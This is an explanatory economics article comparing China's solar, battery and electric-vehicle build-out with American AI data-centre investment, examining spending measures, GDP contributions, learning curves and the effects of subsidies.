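# China's clean-technology build-out and America's AI build-out: what the comparison shows about industrial races

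## What each country is building and how the sums compare

China has spent two decades building the world's biggest solar, battery and electric-vehicle industries, along with a power system of matching size. American companies have invested, mostly since 2022, in the data centres, chips, networks and power supply used to train and run AI models. They now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this.

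Many writers compare these build-outs, chiefly because China's has run long enough to have results and so offers a recent precedent for guessing how the AI contest will go. At the end of 2025, China had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity for solar cells and 84% for batteries, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*, a database by the research firm and MIT that tracks clean-technology projects around the world. Industrial policy, meaning government action to expand chosen industries through subsidies, cheap credit, protection, purchasing or rules, helped China reach those shares.

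People often confuse the argument from precedent, that AI will follow the course solar panels took, with a claim about supplies, that AI data centres need a great deal of electricity and China adds power plants faster than the United States does. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong. Both rely on figures for what each country spends and builds, and the most quoted of those figures measure different things.

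### Capital spending, sales and gigawatts

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as factories, buildings and servers. Microsoft's purchase of a server is capital spending, while the fees customers pay to use it are sales. Adding the two together doesn't measure how much a country is building, though the total may be useful for other purposes, such as estimating how much of the country's economic activity depends on an industry.

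The comparison also needs to separate manufacturing from deployment. Building a solar-panel factory is investment in manufacturing, while building a solar farm is investment in deployment. Totals for "clean-energy investment" usually combine the two, and Rhodium's deployment figures also count electric car purchases, including those by households, as investment.

A data centre houses chips that another company made, and its owner sells what they produce. It is therefore closer to a solar farm than to a panel factory, and the nearest American equivalent of the panel factory would be a chip plant. Comparing China's factories with America's data centres means comparing manufacturing in one industry with deployment in another. The comparison is still common and worth making, since these are the assets for which each country's build-out is best known.

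Gigawatts cause as much confusion as dollars. A power plant's capacity, measured in gigawatts, is the most power it can produce at one moment. The energy it produces over time is measured in gigawatt-hours or, for large amounts, terawatt-hours (a thousand gigawatt-hours). A one-gigawatt plant running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours. Real plants produce less, and the capacity factor is their average output as a share of that maximum. A one-gigawatt solar farm with a capacity factor of 15% produces about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% produces about 7.9, six times as much from the same capacity.

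A data centre's size in gigawatts is the most power it can draw, while a solar-panel factory's is the total capacity of the panels it makes in a year. Running a data centre that draws one gigawatt day and night on solar power would take between six and seven gigawatts of panels, plus some way to supply power at night.

### What the American companies are spending

Four companies account for most of the American sum. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion if Alphabet and Meta spend to the top of their ranges. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), so the plans imply a rise of about 80%.

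Other estimates are similar. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency estimates that five large technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise a further 75% in 2026. The rating agency Moody's projects that six American "hyperscalers", companies that run the largest fleets of data centres, will spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and perhaps close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

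Spending on the AI build-out goes on buildings, land, servers and networking equipment, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff. The buildings are the visible part of a data centre but do not make up most of its value. The servers and their chips provide the compute, or calculating capacity, for AI.

The AI build-out also requires spending on power, much of which does not appear in the technology companies' accounts because others build the plants. Gabbatiss (2026), in *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*, reports the IEA's finding that American investment in gas-fired power tripled in 2025. Data centres and soaring gas-turbine prices were central to the rise, which pushed American spending on fossil-fuelled power above China's.

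The companies' capital spending is the usual but rough measure of the AI build-out. It can overstate the build-out because it includes other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Capital spending can also understate the build-out, because companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them, and leased space can drop out of the headline number. Moody's counted about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments among the six American companies, of which more than $820 billion was for leases that had not yet begun.

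Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) makes the most careful attempt to correct for all this. It starts with the consensus forecast of $794 billion for the hyperscalers and subtracts what those companies were already spending in 2022, because it attributes nearly all the increase since then to AI. It then adds spending by private AI companies, other listed companies with a stake in AI, and firms outside the United States. Where possible, it excludes financial leases, which might otherwise be counted twice. Finally, it uses the reported locations of projects to estimate where the money is spent.

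The bank estimates that AI investment will total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States, or 1.8% of American GDP. The familiar hyperscaler total therefore understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates America's by about the same amount. The bank concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, but two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from official investment and trade data, gave similar totals.

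### What China is spending

The narrowest measure of Chinese investment counts only factories. Investment in clean-technology manufacturing rose from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023, then fell by nearly 70% because companies had built far more capacity than they could profitably use, according to Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart*. It totaled $60 billion in 2025 and has kept falling. The Clean Investment Monitor recorded $24 billion in the first half of 2026, 41% less than a year earlier. These sums include plants for battery minerals and a small amount for low-carbon steel, cement and aviation fuel.

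Deployment is much larger. Rhodium puts all clean investment in China, including power plants, storage and vehicle purchases, at $849 billion in 2025, 3% below the 2024 peak. Investment was only $294 billion in the first half of 2026, after developers rushed to finish solar and wind projects and buyers rushed to get cars before support changed. IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) had forecast 7% growth in China for the year. Reaching that would now require a strong second half.

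The half-year total also shows roughly how much of the Chinese sum is cars. Clean power received $134 billion and factories and industry $24 billion, so the remaining $136 billion or so, 46% of the total, went to electric vehicles. Electric vehicles are a real market, but the American AI totals include nothing comparable.

Other organisations count different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put China's investment in the energy transition at $800 billion in 2025, more than 4% of GDP, as reported in PV Tech's *Global clean energy investment hits record US$2.3 trillion in 2025*. The IEA projected $627 billion. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organisation, estimated about $1.0 trillion, or 7.2 trillion yuan, in Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026). CREA attributes its higher total to wider coverage,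 including factory construction, which BloombergNEF leaves out. For the sectors that the IEA covers, CREA's figure is only $430 billion.

The largest figure in circulation, 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) or 11.4% of China's GDP, also comes from CREA. It combines 7.2 trillion yuan of investment with 8.2 trillion yuan of goods and services sold, though people sometimes quote it as investment alone. The largest single item is the value of electric vehicles produced, at 3.9 trillion yuan. Rail fares and freight charges add another trillion, and electricity from hydroelectric dams, many of them decades old, adds 0.6 trillion. A fair American equivalent would include data-centre investment, everything companies earn from AI, and the revenue of many older businesses. The 11.4% measures how much of China's economy is now clean energy, broadly defined, so it is not comparable with American capital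 spending.

Estimates of what China spends on clean-technology factories differ widely. CREA's table gives $228 billion for electric-vehicle plants in 2025, $38 billion for battery plants and $70 billion for solar plants. The total of $336 billion is more than five times Rhodium's $60 billion. The gap is widest for vehicles. Rhodium estimates that worldwide investment in electric-vehicle factories has never exceeded $38 billion a year.

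Rhodium's and CREA's estimates differ at least partly because of their methods. Rhodium tracks individual projects through company announcements, filings and press reports, and counts investment only once construction has begun. It warns that estimates built on official figures "can often be inflated". CREA uses reported investment where it can and otherwise multiplies physical volumes by unit costs. Rhodium's count probably misses some unannounced re-equipping of existing plants, so the true figure may lie between the two. Both organisations agree that investment in solar factories has fallen steeply, but they disagree about whether Chinese manufacturing investment as a whole is now small.

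### The sums side by side

The table below pairs each Chinese measure with the closest American one. The Chinese figures are for 2025 except where marked, and the American ones are for 2026. The GDP shares are based on a GDP of about $18.8 trillion for China and about $32.3 trillion for the United States. These totals are implied by CREA's statement that $2.14 trillion is 11.4% of China's GDP and Goldman's statement that $581 billion is 1.8% of US GDP.

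| Comparison | China, clean technology | Share of GDP | United States, AI | Share of GDP | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories (Rhodium Group) against the four companies' capital spending | $60bn | 0.3% | $740bn | 2.3% | US, 12 to 1 |
| The same, at China's 2023 peak | $189bn | 1.0% of 2025 GDP | $740bn | 2.3% | US, 4 to 1 |
| Factories (CREA, in Carbon Brief) against the four companies' capital spending | $336bn | 1.8% | $740bn | 2.3% | US, 2 to 1 |
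| All clean investment (Rhodium Group) against all AI investment inside the US (Goldman Sachs) | $849bn | 4.5% | $581bn | 1.8% | China, 1.5 to 1 |
| All clean investment (CREA, in Carbon Brief) against the same | $1,001bn | 5.3% | $581bn | 1.8% | China, 1.7 to 1 |
| Investment plus sales (CREA, in Carbon Brief) | $2,144bn | 11.4% | no equivalent | – | – |

Depending on which published figures are used, the American build-out can look anywhere from twelve times as large as the Chinese one to smaller than it. The result depends most on whether China's total covers only factories or all clean investment. Measuring investment as a share of GDP strengthens China's position in every comparison, because its economy is smaller at market exchange rates. A Chinese lead of 1.5 to 1 in dollars becomes 2.5 to 1 as a share of GDP. CREA's figure for Chinese factories and Goldman's figure for AI inside the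 United States each equal 1.8% of the respective country's GDP.

The comparison also depends on the year. In 2025 the four American companies spent about $410 billion in total, not only on AI, which was less than half of Rhodium's total for China that year. By the first half of 2026 the gap had closed. China's clean investment was $294 billion, and half of Goldman's annual figure for American AI is about $290 billion. Without electric cars, China's half-year figure drops to roughly $158 billion, well below the American one. China's investment tends to be higher in the second half of the year, so the full-year comparison may be more favorable to China.

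Annual sums also don't show how long each country has kept investing. CREA's investment figures for 2022 to 2025 add up to 23.6 trillion yuan, or about $3.3 trillion. Goldman estimates that AI investment in all countries from 2022 to the end of 2026 will total $1.8 trillion. American AI investment has grown much faster than China's clean-technology investment, but its cumulative total is much smaller. Goldman forecasts that American AI investment will reach 2.8% of the country's GDP in 2028, within the 2% to 5% range at which investment in earlier technologies of comparable breadth peaked.

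Dollars are an imperfect measure of physical construction, too. Land and building work cost less in China, and solar panels cost far less than they did a few years ago, so a flat dollar budget in China can pay for a growing amount of equipment.

### How much growth each build-out adds

The effects on economic growth look similar at first sight. CREA calculated that clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth in 2025. In the United States, Soto and colleagues estimated that spending on AI added about 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

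The Chinese estimate comes from the same 15.4 trillion yuan. CREA adds up the value of investment and sales in each sector, corrects for price changes, and measures how much the total grew. To avoid double counting, it picks points in the supply chain that do not overlap. For instance, it counts a battery inside a Chinese car only as part of the car, but counts an exported battery separately. The clean sectors started at roughly 10% of the economy and grew by 18% in 2025, so they contributed about 1.8 of the 5.0 percentage points of growth that China reported, which gives CREA's figure of 37%.

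CREA also states that China would have grown by 3.5% without these sectors. That figure is the growth rate of the rest of the economy, which made up 90% of GDP and contributed 3.2 points of the 5.0% total. Subtracting 3.5 from 5.0 would therefore understate the sectors' contribution, giving only 1.5 points, or 30% of growth.

Soto and colleagues had a harder task because the American national accounts have no line for AI. They used four categories that AI is known to increase: software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. Each category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its annualised real growth. A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes about 0.02 × 4 × 5, or 0.4 percentage points. A small extra term corrects for the difference between multiplying a quarter's growth by four and compounding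 it over four quarters.

Soto and colleagues then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts, because GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company installs a $100 imported server, the accounts add $100 for investment and subtract $100 for imports, leaving GDP unchanged. Much AI equipment is imported, so investment alone would greatly overstate the effect on GDP. Soto and colleagues first multiply the trade figures by capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods, since some imported computers go to households.

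The deduction for imports is large. In the first quarter of 2026, the spending added about 1.18 points and imports removed 0.45, leaving 0.73. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending added 0.75 points and imports removed 0.61, leaving 0.14. The net contribution averaged a little above 0.4 points over the two quarters, so citing 0.73 alone reports only the stronger quarter.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts all growth in business software as AI, along with power lines unrelated to AI, such as one to a new car plant. It leaves out networking gear because the official category also contains mobile phones. It deducts only imports of computer hardware, which Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, whose research Axios cites, found made up only about half of America's AI-related imports. Imported cooling systems and electrical equipment make up much of the rest. The estimate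 also changes with the official data. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the same team's estimate for the same quarter as 0.63 points out of 1.6, presumably from an earlier release of the GDP figures.

So the two "thirds" are only loosely comparable. CREA's estimate covers a whole year, while the one by Soto and colleagues covers a single quarter. CREA does not subtract imports, which it considers small. Its main example is imported chips, which make up less than 3% of the value of an electric vehicle. CREA also includes sales, while the American estimate counts only investment, not what customers pay for AI.

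Counting only investment roughly removes this last difference. In CREA's table, investment supplied 38% of the clean sectors' growth and production the other 62%. Investment therefore contributed about 0.7 of the 1.8 points, almost exactly the American figure for the first quarter of 2026. But 0.7 points was 35% of American growth in that quarter and only 14% of Chinese growth in 2025. In the previous quarter, AI investment accounted for hardly any of America's growth.

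CREA's other headline claim, that clean energy supplied more than 90% of the rise in Chinese investment, needs more caution. China has two official measures of investment. In 2025, gross capital formation, the one used in GDP, rose by 2%, while fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8%. CREA used gross capital formation, which was reasonable for a study of GDP, but it could not have made the same claim using fixed-asset investment, because that measure did not rise.

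None of these calculations shows what would have happened without the build-outs. Workers and capital would have gone elsewhere, and some of that activity would also have counted as growth.

### The comparison in reverse

China is also building data centres and America is also building battery factories, but America spends far more on AI. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading American hyperscalers invest about eight dollars in AI infrastructure for every dollar invested by China's four biggest firms. Ma adds that the Carnegie Endowment's own estimate is similar.

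Moody's estimates that American technology companies' capital spending is about six times that of their Chinese peers. It expects the leading Chinese companies to increase their capital spending from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Company accounts for the second quarter of 2026 show a similar gap. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 131.9 billion yuan, or about $19.5 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $107.9 billion, five and a half times as much, excluding Amazon, the biggest American spender. The ratios differ at least partly because analysts include different companies.

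The ratio of Chinese to American investment has also held fairly steady as both have grown. In 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest a little over $70 billion in 2026, or 15% to 20% of the American figure. Moody's now forecasts about twice that amount for the Chinese firms, and American plans have grown roughly in proportion.

The gap is far smaller in data-centre capacity. According to Caixin Global, the IEA put American capacity at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Chinese capacity at 28. The IEA expects these to reach 100 and 67 gigawatts in 2030, which means America would add 48 gigawatts and China 39. American spending is six or eight times China's, but its expected additions are only about 1.2 times as large, a difference that is hard to explain by cheap land and labour alone. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies rely heavily on state-backed data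 centres, which would keep part of the country's spending out of their accounts. Another likely reason is that chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, while the gigawatt figures include data centres with no advanced chips. For the same reason, data-centre capacity in gigawatts is a poor guide to compute.

Clean investment in the United States reached a record $278 billion in 2025, according to the American edition of Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*. Households and businesses spent $135 billion of that on electric cars, heat pumps, rooftop panels and home batteries. Another $101 billion went to large power and industrial projects, and $42 billion went to factories. China's total was three times as large. BloombergNEF uses a wider definition, which puts the American total at $378 billion and China's at about twice that, as RenewEconomy reported.

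The two countries are closer in factory investment. America invested $42 billion in 2025, against China's $60 billion by Rhodium's count, and in the second quarter of 2026 the figures were $8 billion and $11 billion. This near-parity is recent, and it is a poor guide to what each country can make. American factory investment rose from $9 billion in 2021 to $50 billion in 2024, then fell by 17% before many of the planned plants existed. China's investment fell after its plants were running, and since it already owns most of the world's solar and battery factories, it does not need to keep building them at the old rate.

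Rhodium's country figures also leave out what Chinese companies build abroad. Semafor reported that the research firm Atlas Public Policy sorted $1.1 trillion of clean-energy manufacturing investment between 2019 and 2025 by the investor's nationality. Chinese companies accounted for more than $500 billion, including about $136 billion for factories outside China. American companies supplied only 40% of the roughly $236 billion invested in the United States.

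## How China scaled up solar panels, batteries and their inputs

American engineers built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Chinese companies entered both industries later and came to lead them by manufacturing cheaply in very large numbers. Chinese governments helped at nearly every stage, using different policies at different times, and foreign governments subsidized much of the early demand for solar panels.

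### Solar panels

Making a solar panel takes four main stages. Refineries purify silicon into polysilicon. Other plants melt the polysilicon, cast it into blocks and slice the blocks into thin wafers. Cell factories turn the wafers into cells, which convert light into electricity. Assembly plants then wire the cells together behind glass to make a panel, or module.

China's early solar manufacturers depended on other countries for technology, money and customers. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) describes start-ups with foreign backers, research partnerships, and technologies that Chinese companies licensed from overseas laboratories and then mass-produced. Many of the customers were European. Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity, so developers there bought panels long before solar power could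 compete with coal.

China's central government named solar a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2001 to 2005, but city governments did the most to attract factories. From 2007 they offered manufacturers subsidies, tax breaks, discounted land and cash investment, according to *Ray of Hope?*, a study of Chinese solar policy by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025). State-owned banks added cheap loans. Some cities worked closely with a single company, as Wuxi did with Suntech and Xinyu with LDK Solar.

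City officials had personal reasons to support local industry, because their promotion depends partly on local economic growth. Many cities and provinces therefore backed the same industries at the same time. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues cite a count of more than 770,000 Chinese industrial-policy documents, 84% of them from governments below the national level. The annual output of Chinese solar companies grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, a roughly 160-fold increase.

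Rivalry between local governments also led to duplication, and it still does. In 2025 Xi Jinping complained that provinces were all proposing projects in artificial intelligence, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" (quoted in DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the research organisation RAND).

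The 2008 financial crisis and later cuts to European subsidies took away much of the foreign demand these factories had been built to serve. Beijing replaced it with domestic demand by subsidising solar installations from 2009 and introducing feed-in tariffs in 2011, which guaranteed solar farms a fixed, above-market price for their electricity. Developers can borrow against a guaranteed price, and their steady orders make it safer to build a panel factory. National installation targets gave manufacturers another reason to expect growth.

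Chinese companies also moved into every stage of production, from polysilicon to modules, which lowered costs and gave each stage nearby customers. A trade dispute helped them in polysilicon. Helveston and colleagues recount that American companies were dominant suppliers until China retaliated against American tariffs on its panels.

As solar power became cheaper, the government reduced its support. In 2018 it began to replace feed-in tariffs with auctions, in which developers bid to supply power at the lowest price. This kept demand going at less public expense. Developers rushed to finish projects in April and May 2025, before the last phase-out took effect on 1 June, according to Columbia Business School.

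Support for factories did not shrink at the same pace. Investment in solar manufacturing kept rising until 2023, when plants announced between 2020 and 2022 began to open. The industry ended up with severe overcapacity, meaning more capacity than it could use at prices that covered its costs. The price of Chinese modules fell by 60% between 2022 and 2024, according to Rhodium Group. Buyers benefited, but many manufacturers lost money. By 2025, investment in Chinese solar factories had fallen to $16 billion, 80% below its peak.

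### Batteries

The battery industry developed in a more closed market. Most of its early customers were Chinese carmakers, and China traded few electric cars or car batteries with other countries before 2020. China subsidised electric-car buyers from 2010 to 2022. Rhodium Group credits the national purchase subsidies of 2013 with creating the demand that gave rise to CATL and BYD, now the country's best-known battery makers.

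South Korean and Japanese battery makers, then more efficient than their Chinese rivals, had also invested in China. But from 2016 to 2019, a car qualified for the subsidy only if its battery came from a maker on a government-approved list, which included only domestic producers. Carmakers therefore moved their orders to Chinese suppliers. The Stanford SCCEI research brief *It's Not Just Subsidies* concludes that the experience of filling these orders helped CATL and BYD cut costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung.

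In 2018 China added a "dual-credit" rule, which required a certain share of each carmaker's production to be electric. Companies that exceeded their target earned credits, which they could sell to companies that fell short. BYD and Tesla earned billions by selling credits. The rule also moved part of the cost of supporting electric cars from the public budget to makers of petrol cars. Provinces contributed grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, investment funds and industrial parks.

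As in solar, Chinese companies built up the whole supply chain for batteries. They mined minerals at home and abroad, refined them, and made cathodes and other cell components. Refining matters for quality as well as supply, because tiny impurities can ruin a cell. Chinese carmakers also favoured lithium iron phosphate batteries, which store less energy for their weight but avoid costly cobalt. This chemistry's share of the world market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023.

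It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the state. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that neither policy nor competition would have been enough alone. Many companies entered the market and competed hard, and government support gave them customers, chargers and common standards.

### The learning curve

The learning curve is the tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Its simplest formula is:

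C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the unit cost when a total of Q₀ units have been made, and C is the unit cost when the total reaches Q. The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total doubles, equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the learning rate is 20%.

The table shows how the cost of a product that starts at $100 changes under three learning rates that researchers have estimated for batteries or solar panels.

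| Doublings | Cumulative production | Cost at 7.5% | Cost at 20% | Cost at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | $93 | $80 | $67 |
| 2 | 4 | $86 | $64 | $45 |
| 3 | 8 | $79 | $51 | $30 |
| 4 | 16 | $73 | $41 | $20 |
| 5 | 32 | $68 | $33 | $14 |

Cumulative production doubles faster in a young industry than in a mature one. Going from one unit to two takes one more unit, but going from 16 to 32 takes 16 more. A company or country that expands early can therefore cut its costs substantially with fairly little production.

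Solar power has fitted the pattern well. World solar capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, while panel prices fell by 91%. Capacity doubled about 7.4 times, so prices fell by an average of 28% per doubling.

This calculation attributes the entire fall in prices to experience. Prices can also fall because factories are bigger, because materials are cheaper, or because manufacturers accept lower profits. Helveston and colleagues deal with one of these by including the price of polysilicon in their equation:

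ln(price) = constant + β × ln(cumulative capacity) + γ × ln(polysilicon price)

Here β is the same as −b above, and γ measures how strongly panel prices follow polysilicon prices. Using data from 2006 to 2020, Helveston and colleagues estimate learning rates of 20% in Germany, 26% in the United States and 33% in China. The rates differ even though panels are traded worldwide, which suggests they reflect more than what factories learned. They acknowledge that they could not separate out the effects of subsidies and tariffs, and that part of China's rate may be due to larger factories.

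The price collapse after 2022 shows how much profit margins can matter. Even at the Chinese learning rate, a 60% fall would require cumulative capacity to grow almost fivefold. The world had more than 700 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2020 and added less than 1,000 gigawatts in 2023 and 2024 combined, so capacity grew by a factor of less than two and a half over those two years. Learning could explain a fall of at most 40%, or only 25% at the German rate. Cheaper polysilicon and shrinking margins probably explain most of the rest. The distinction matters for forecasting because savings from learning tend to last, while prices that fall below cost can recover once some manufacturers close.

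*Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes more thoroughly for batteries. It uses data on electric-car sales and each model's battery supplier from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which made up more than 95% of the world market. Because battery costs are trade secrets, the paper infers them from car prices, buyers' sensitivity to price, and a model of how carmakers and battery suppliers bargain.

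Suppliers with more experience may have lower costs because of it, or they may have sold more because their costs were already low. To separate the two, Barwick and colleagues use differences in subsidies between countries. A supplier whose batteries went into cars sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. If its costs also fell faster, experience is the likely cause.

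The estimated learning rate for batteries is 7.5%, well below the solar figures. Learning by battery makers accounts for 35.5% of the fall in battery costs over the period, and technical progress across the industry accounts for another 39.9%. The remaining quarter comes from experience in assembling cars, changes in battery chemistry, input prices and scale. A revised version of the paper raises the learning rate to 9.2% and may also change these shares. The estimates depend on the model used to infer costs, although they held up under several versions of that model.

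Part of this learning is reducing scrap. Tesla and Panasonic's battery factory in Nevada initially threw away 80% to 90% of its output and took years to bring that down to 15%. At 80% scrap, a factory has to make five cells for every one it can sell, compared with about 1.2 at 15%. Engineers reduce scrap by adjusting hundreds of settings on a production line, and they can learn much of how to do this only by running one.

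### Whether the subsidies worked

China's solar industry might have grown without subsidies, since costs were falling and world demand was rising anyway. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues tested this by comparing Chinese cities. They searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found that 43 of 358 cities had adopted a total of 78 solar subsidies by 2020. They then matched the subsidies to records for 1,718 solar manufacturers.

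Cities that subsidised solar may already have differed from those that did not. The researchers therefore compared each group of cities that began subsidies in the same year with cities that never offered them, weighted so that the two groups' earlier trends matched. They used the gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the subsidies' effect.

Solar companies' patents rose by 64% in the subsidised cities, from about 13 to 21.5 a year in the average city, and the number of solar companies rose by about 21%. The effects grew over time and lasted at least 13 years. Chinese patents vary in quality, but the result was similar when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it.

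The type of subsidy made a big difference. Production subsidies more than doubled patenting, and cities that subsidised both production and innovation did better still. Subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on local manufacturers, presumably because buyers could get panels from other cities. Demand may still have mattered to the industry as a whole.

In a 2026 version of the study, patents and revenue also rose in cities next to the subsidised ones, so the subsidies appear to have helped neighbouring cities more than they hurt them by drawing business away. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of the Chinese economy that includes trade between cities and the spread of knowledge between companies. In the model, subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices, 45% of the growth in innovation and 38% of the growth in revenue.

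In the model, China's benefit is also $1.65 for each dollar of subsidy, or $3.24 including the value of lower carbon emissions. The true gain is probably smaller, because the $1.65 measures the change in companies' revenue. Some of that revenue covers wages and materials, and those workers and materials could have produced something else. The subsidy amounts are also estimates from the model, and the data end in 2020, before the worst of the overcapacity.

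Giving every city the same subsidies at the same total cost would have produced almost the same benefit, so there is little sign that local governments were especially good at deciding where to build. Spending far more of the money on innovation would have raised the return to $5.24 per dollar. That result is less certain, because no city subsidised innovation alone and the estimate depends on how easily knowledge spreads. Halving the effect of knowledge spreading cut the gain to consumers under the innovation-heavy policy from 52% to 27%.

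For batteries, Barwick and colleagues find that subsidies and learning reinforced each other. Subsidies brought in buyers, the extra production lowered costs, and lower prices brought in more buyers. Without learning, subsidies around the world would have raised electric-car sales by about 30%, but together the two raised sales by 170%. A separate paper, *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), found that a 10% increase in a company's electric-vehicle incentives led to about 4% more innovation in electric vehicles.

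The country that paid for a subsidy did not always receive most of the benefit. The United States spent $13.1 billion on electric-car subsidies, which produced net gains of about $16.5 billion worldwide. The United States and Canada received 49% of those gains, and battery makers in Japan and South Korea received 28%. European countries kept 26% of the gains from their own subsidies, while China kept nearly 93% because it imported few electric cars and most of its carmakers bought Chinese batteries.

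China's approved list of battery makers raised costs by shifting production from efficient Korean and Japanese factories to Chinese ones that were then more expensive. Barwick and colleagues estimate the loss to Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America at $5.9 billion. Chinese car buyers paid higher prices. Chinese carmakers lost at first but benefited later, as their suppliers gained experience.

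The list was worthwhile for China because the government introduced it when battery makers still had a lot to learn and costs were falling quickly. If China had done so in 2021 instead of 2016, the losses to Chinese consumers would have exceeded the gains to battery makers. A country that copied the policy today should not expect the same result, because the technology is more mature.

International trade also lowered costs. Helveston and colleagues estimate that solar panel prices in 2020 would have been 54% higher in China, 83% higher in Germany and 107% higher in the United States if each country had moved over ten years to buying only from its own manufacturers. The global market saved the three countries $67 billion between 2008 and 2020, of which China saved $36 billion, the United States $24 billion and Germany $7 billion. A similar shift starting in 2020 would raise prices in 2030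 by roughly 20% to 30%.

These figures assume that each country would have installed just as many panels at the higher prices. They may also overstate the savings, since large factories in America or Germany could have achieved some of the same economies of scale. Still, they suggest that China's gain from the solar build-out was not everyone else's loss, because foreign buyers got much cheaper panels even though foreign manufacturers lost business.

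### What the policies cost

Solar panels and batteries are two of China's best results, so studying them alone gives too favourable a picture of its industrial policy. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that opposes most industrial policy, argues that China's failures in aircraft and semiconductors have greatly outnumbered its successes.

Estimates of industrial support across the whole economy include the failures. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), puts the combined cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and discounted land at about 4% of GDP a year. Given the size of China's economy in 2025, that is roughly $750 billion, about as much as the four big American technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

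They also estimate that these policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2% by misallocating workers and capital. Subsidies lead favoured industries to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulation hold production down in others. The estimate covers only the loss from this misallocation, not any offsetting benefit from cheaper technology.

The 4% estimate may be too high. DiPippo and colleagues compare it with an earlier estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, of at least 1.7% of GDP in 2019. Its estimates were 0.39% for the United States and 0.67% for South Korea. The IMF researchers value cheap credit and land more highly, and they assume unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones. Listed companies received 30% to 50% of all industrial subsidies between 2007 and 2013, which suggests they may not be typical.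 But both estimates leave out government purchasing and protection from foreign rivals, such as the battery list.

The solar study and the IMF paper can both be right, because a country can earn a good return on solar subsidies and still lose money on industrial policy overall. Nobody can tell from the solar and battery results how likely the next industry is to turn out the same way.

China also has less money for industrial support than it did, because local governments relied on selling land to property developers and that income has collapsed. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Beijing now relies more on state investment funds, directed lending and instructions to companies, which move some of the cost off the public budget and make it harder to measure.

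### The American attempt

The United States tried a similar approach with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The law gave manufacturers a tax credit for each component they made. It also supported demand through credits of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars and long-term credits for clean electricity. Stricter vehicle-emission standards gave carmakers another reason to expect sales. American factory investment grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2024, and batteries accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

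In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut much of this support. Buyers hurried to use the tax credit for electric cars before it ended that September, and spending on electric cars fell by 43% in the following quarter. By January 2026 dealers had enough unsold electric cars for 168 days of sales, up from 46 in September. The government also loosened emission standards. Rhodium Group now expects electric cars to make up 18% to 36% of American passenger-car sales in 2032. Before the changes, it expected 56% to 69%.

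As factory investment fell in 2025, companies cancelled 24 projects worth $22.5 billion. The supply chain for electric vehicles accounted for 97% of the cancelled investment.

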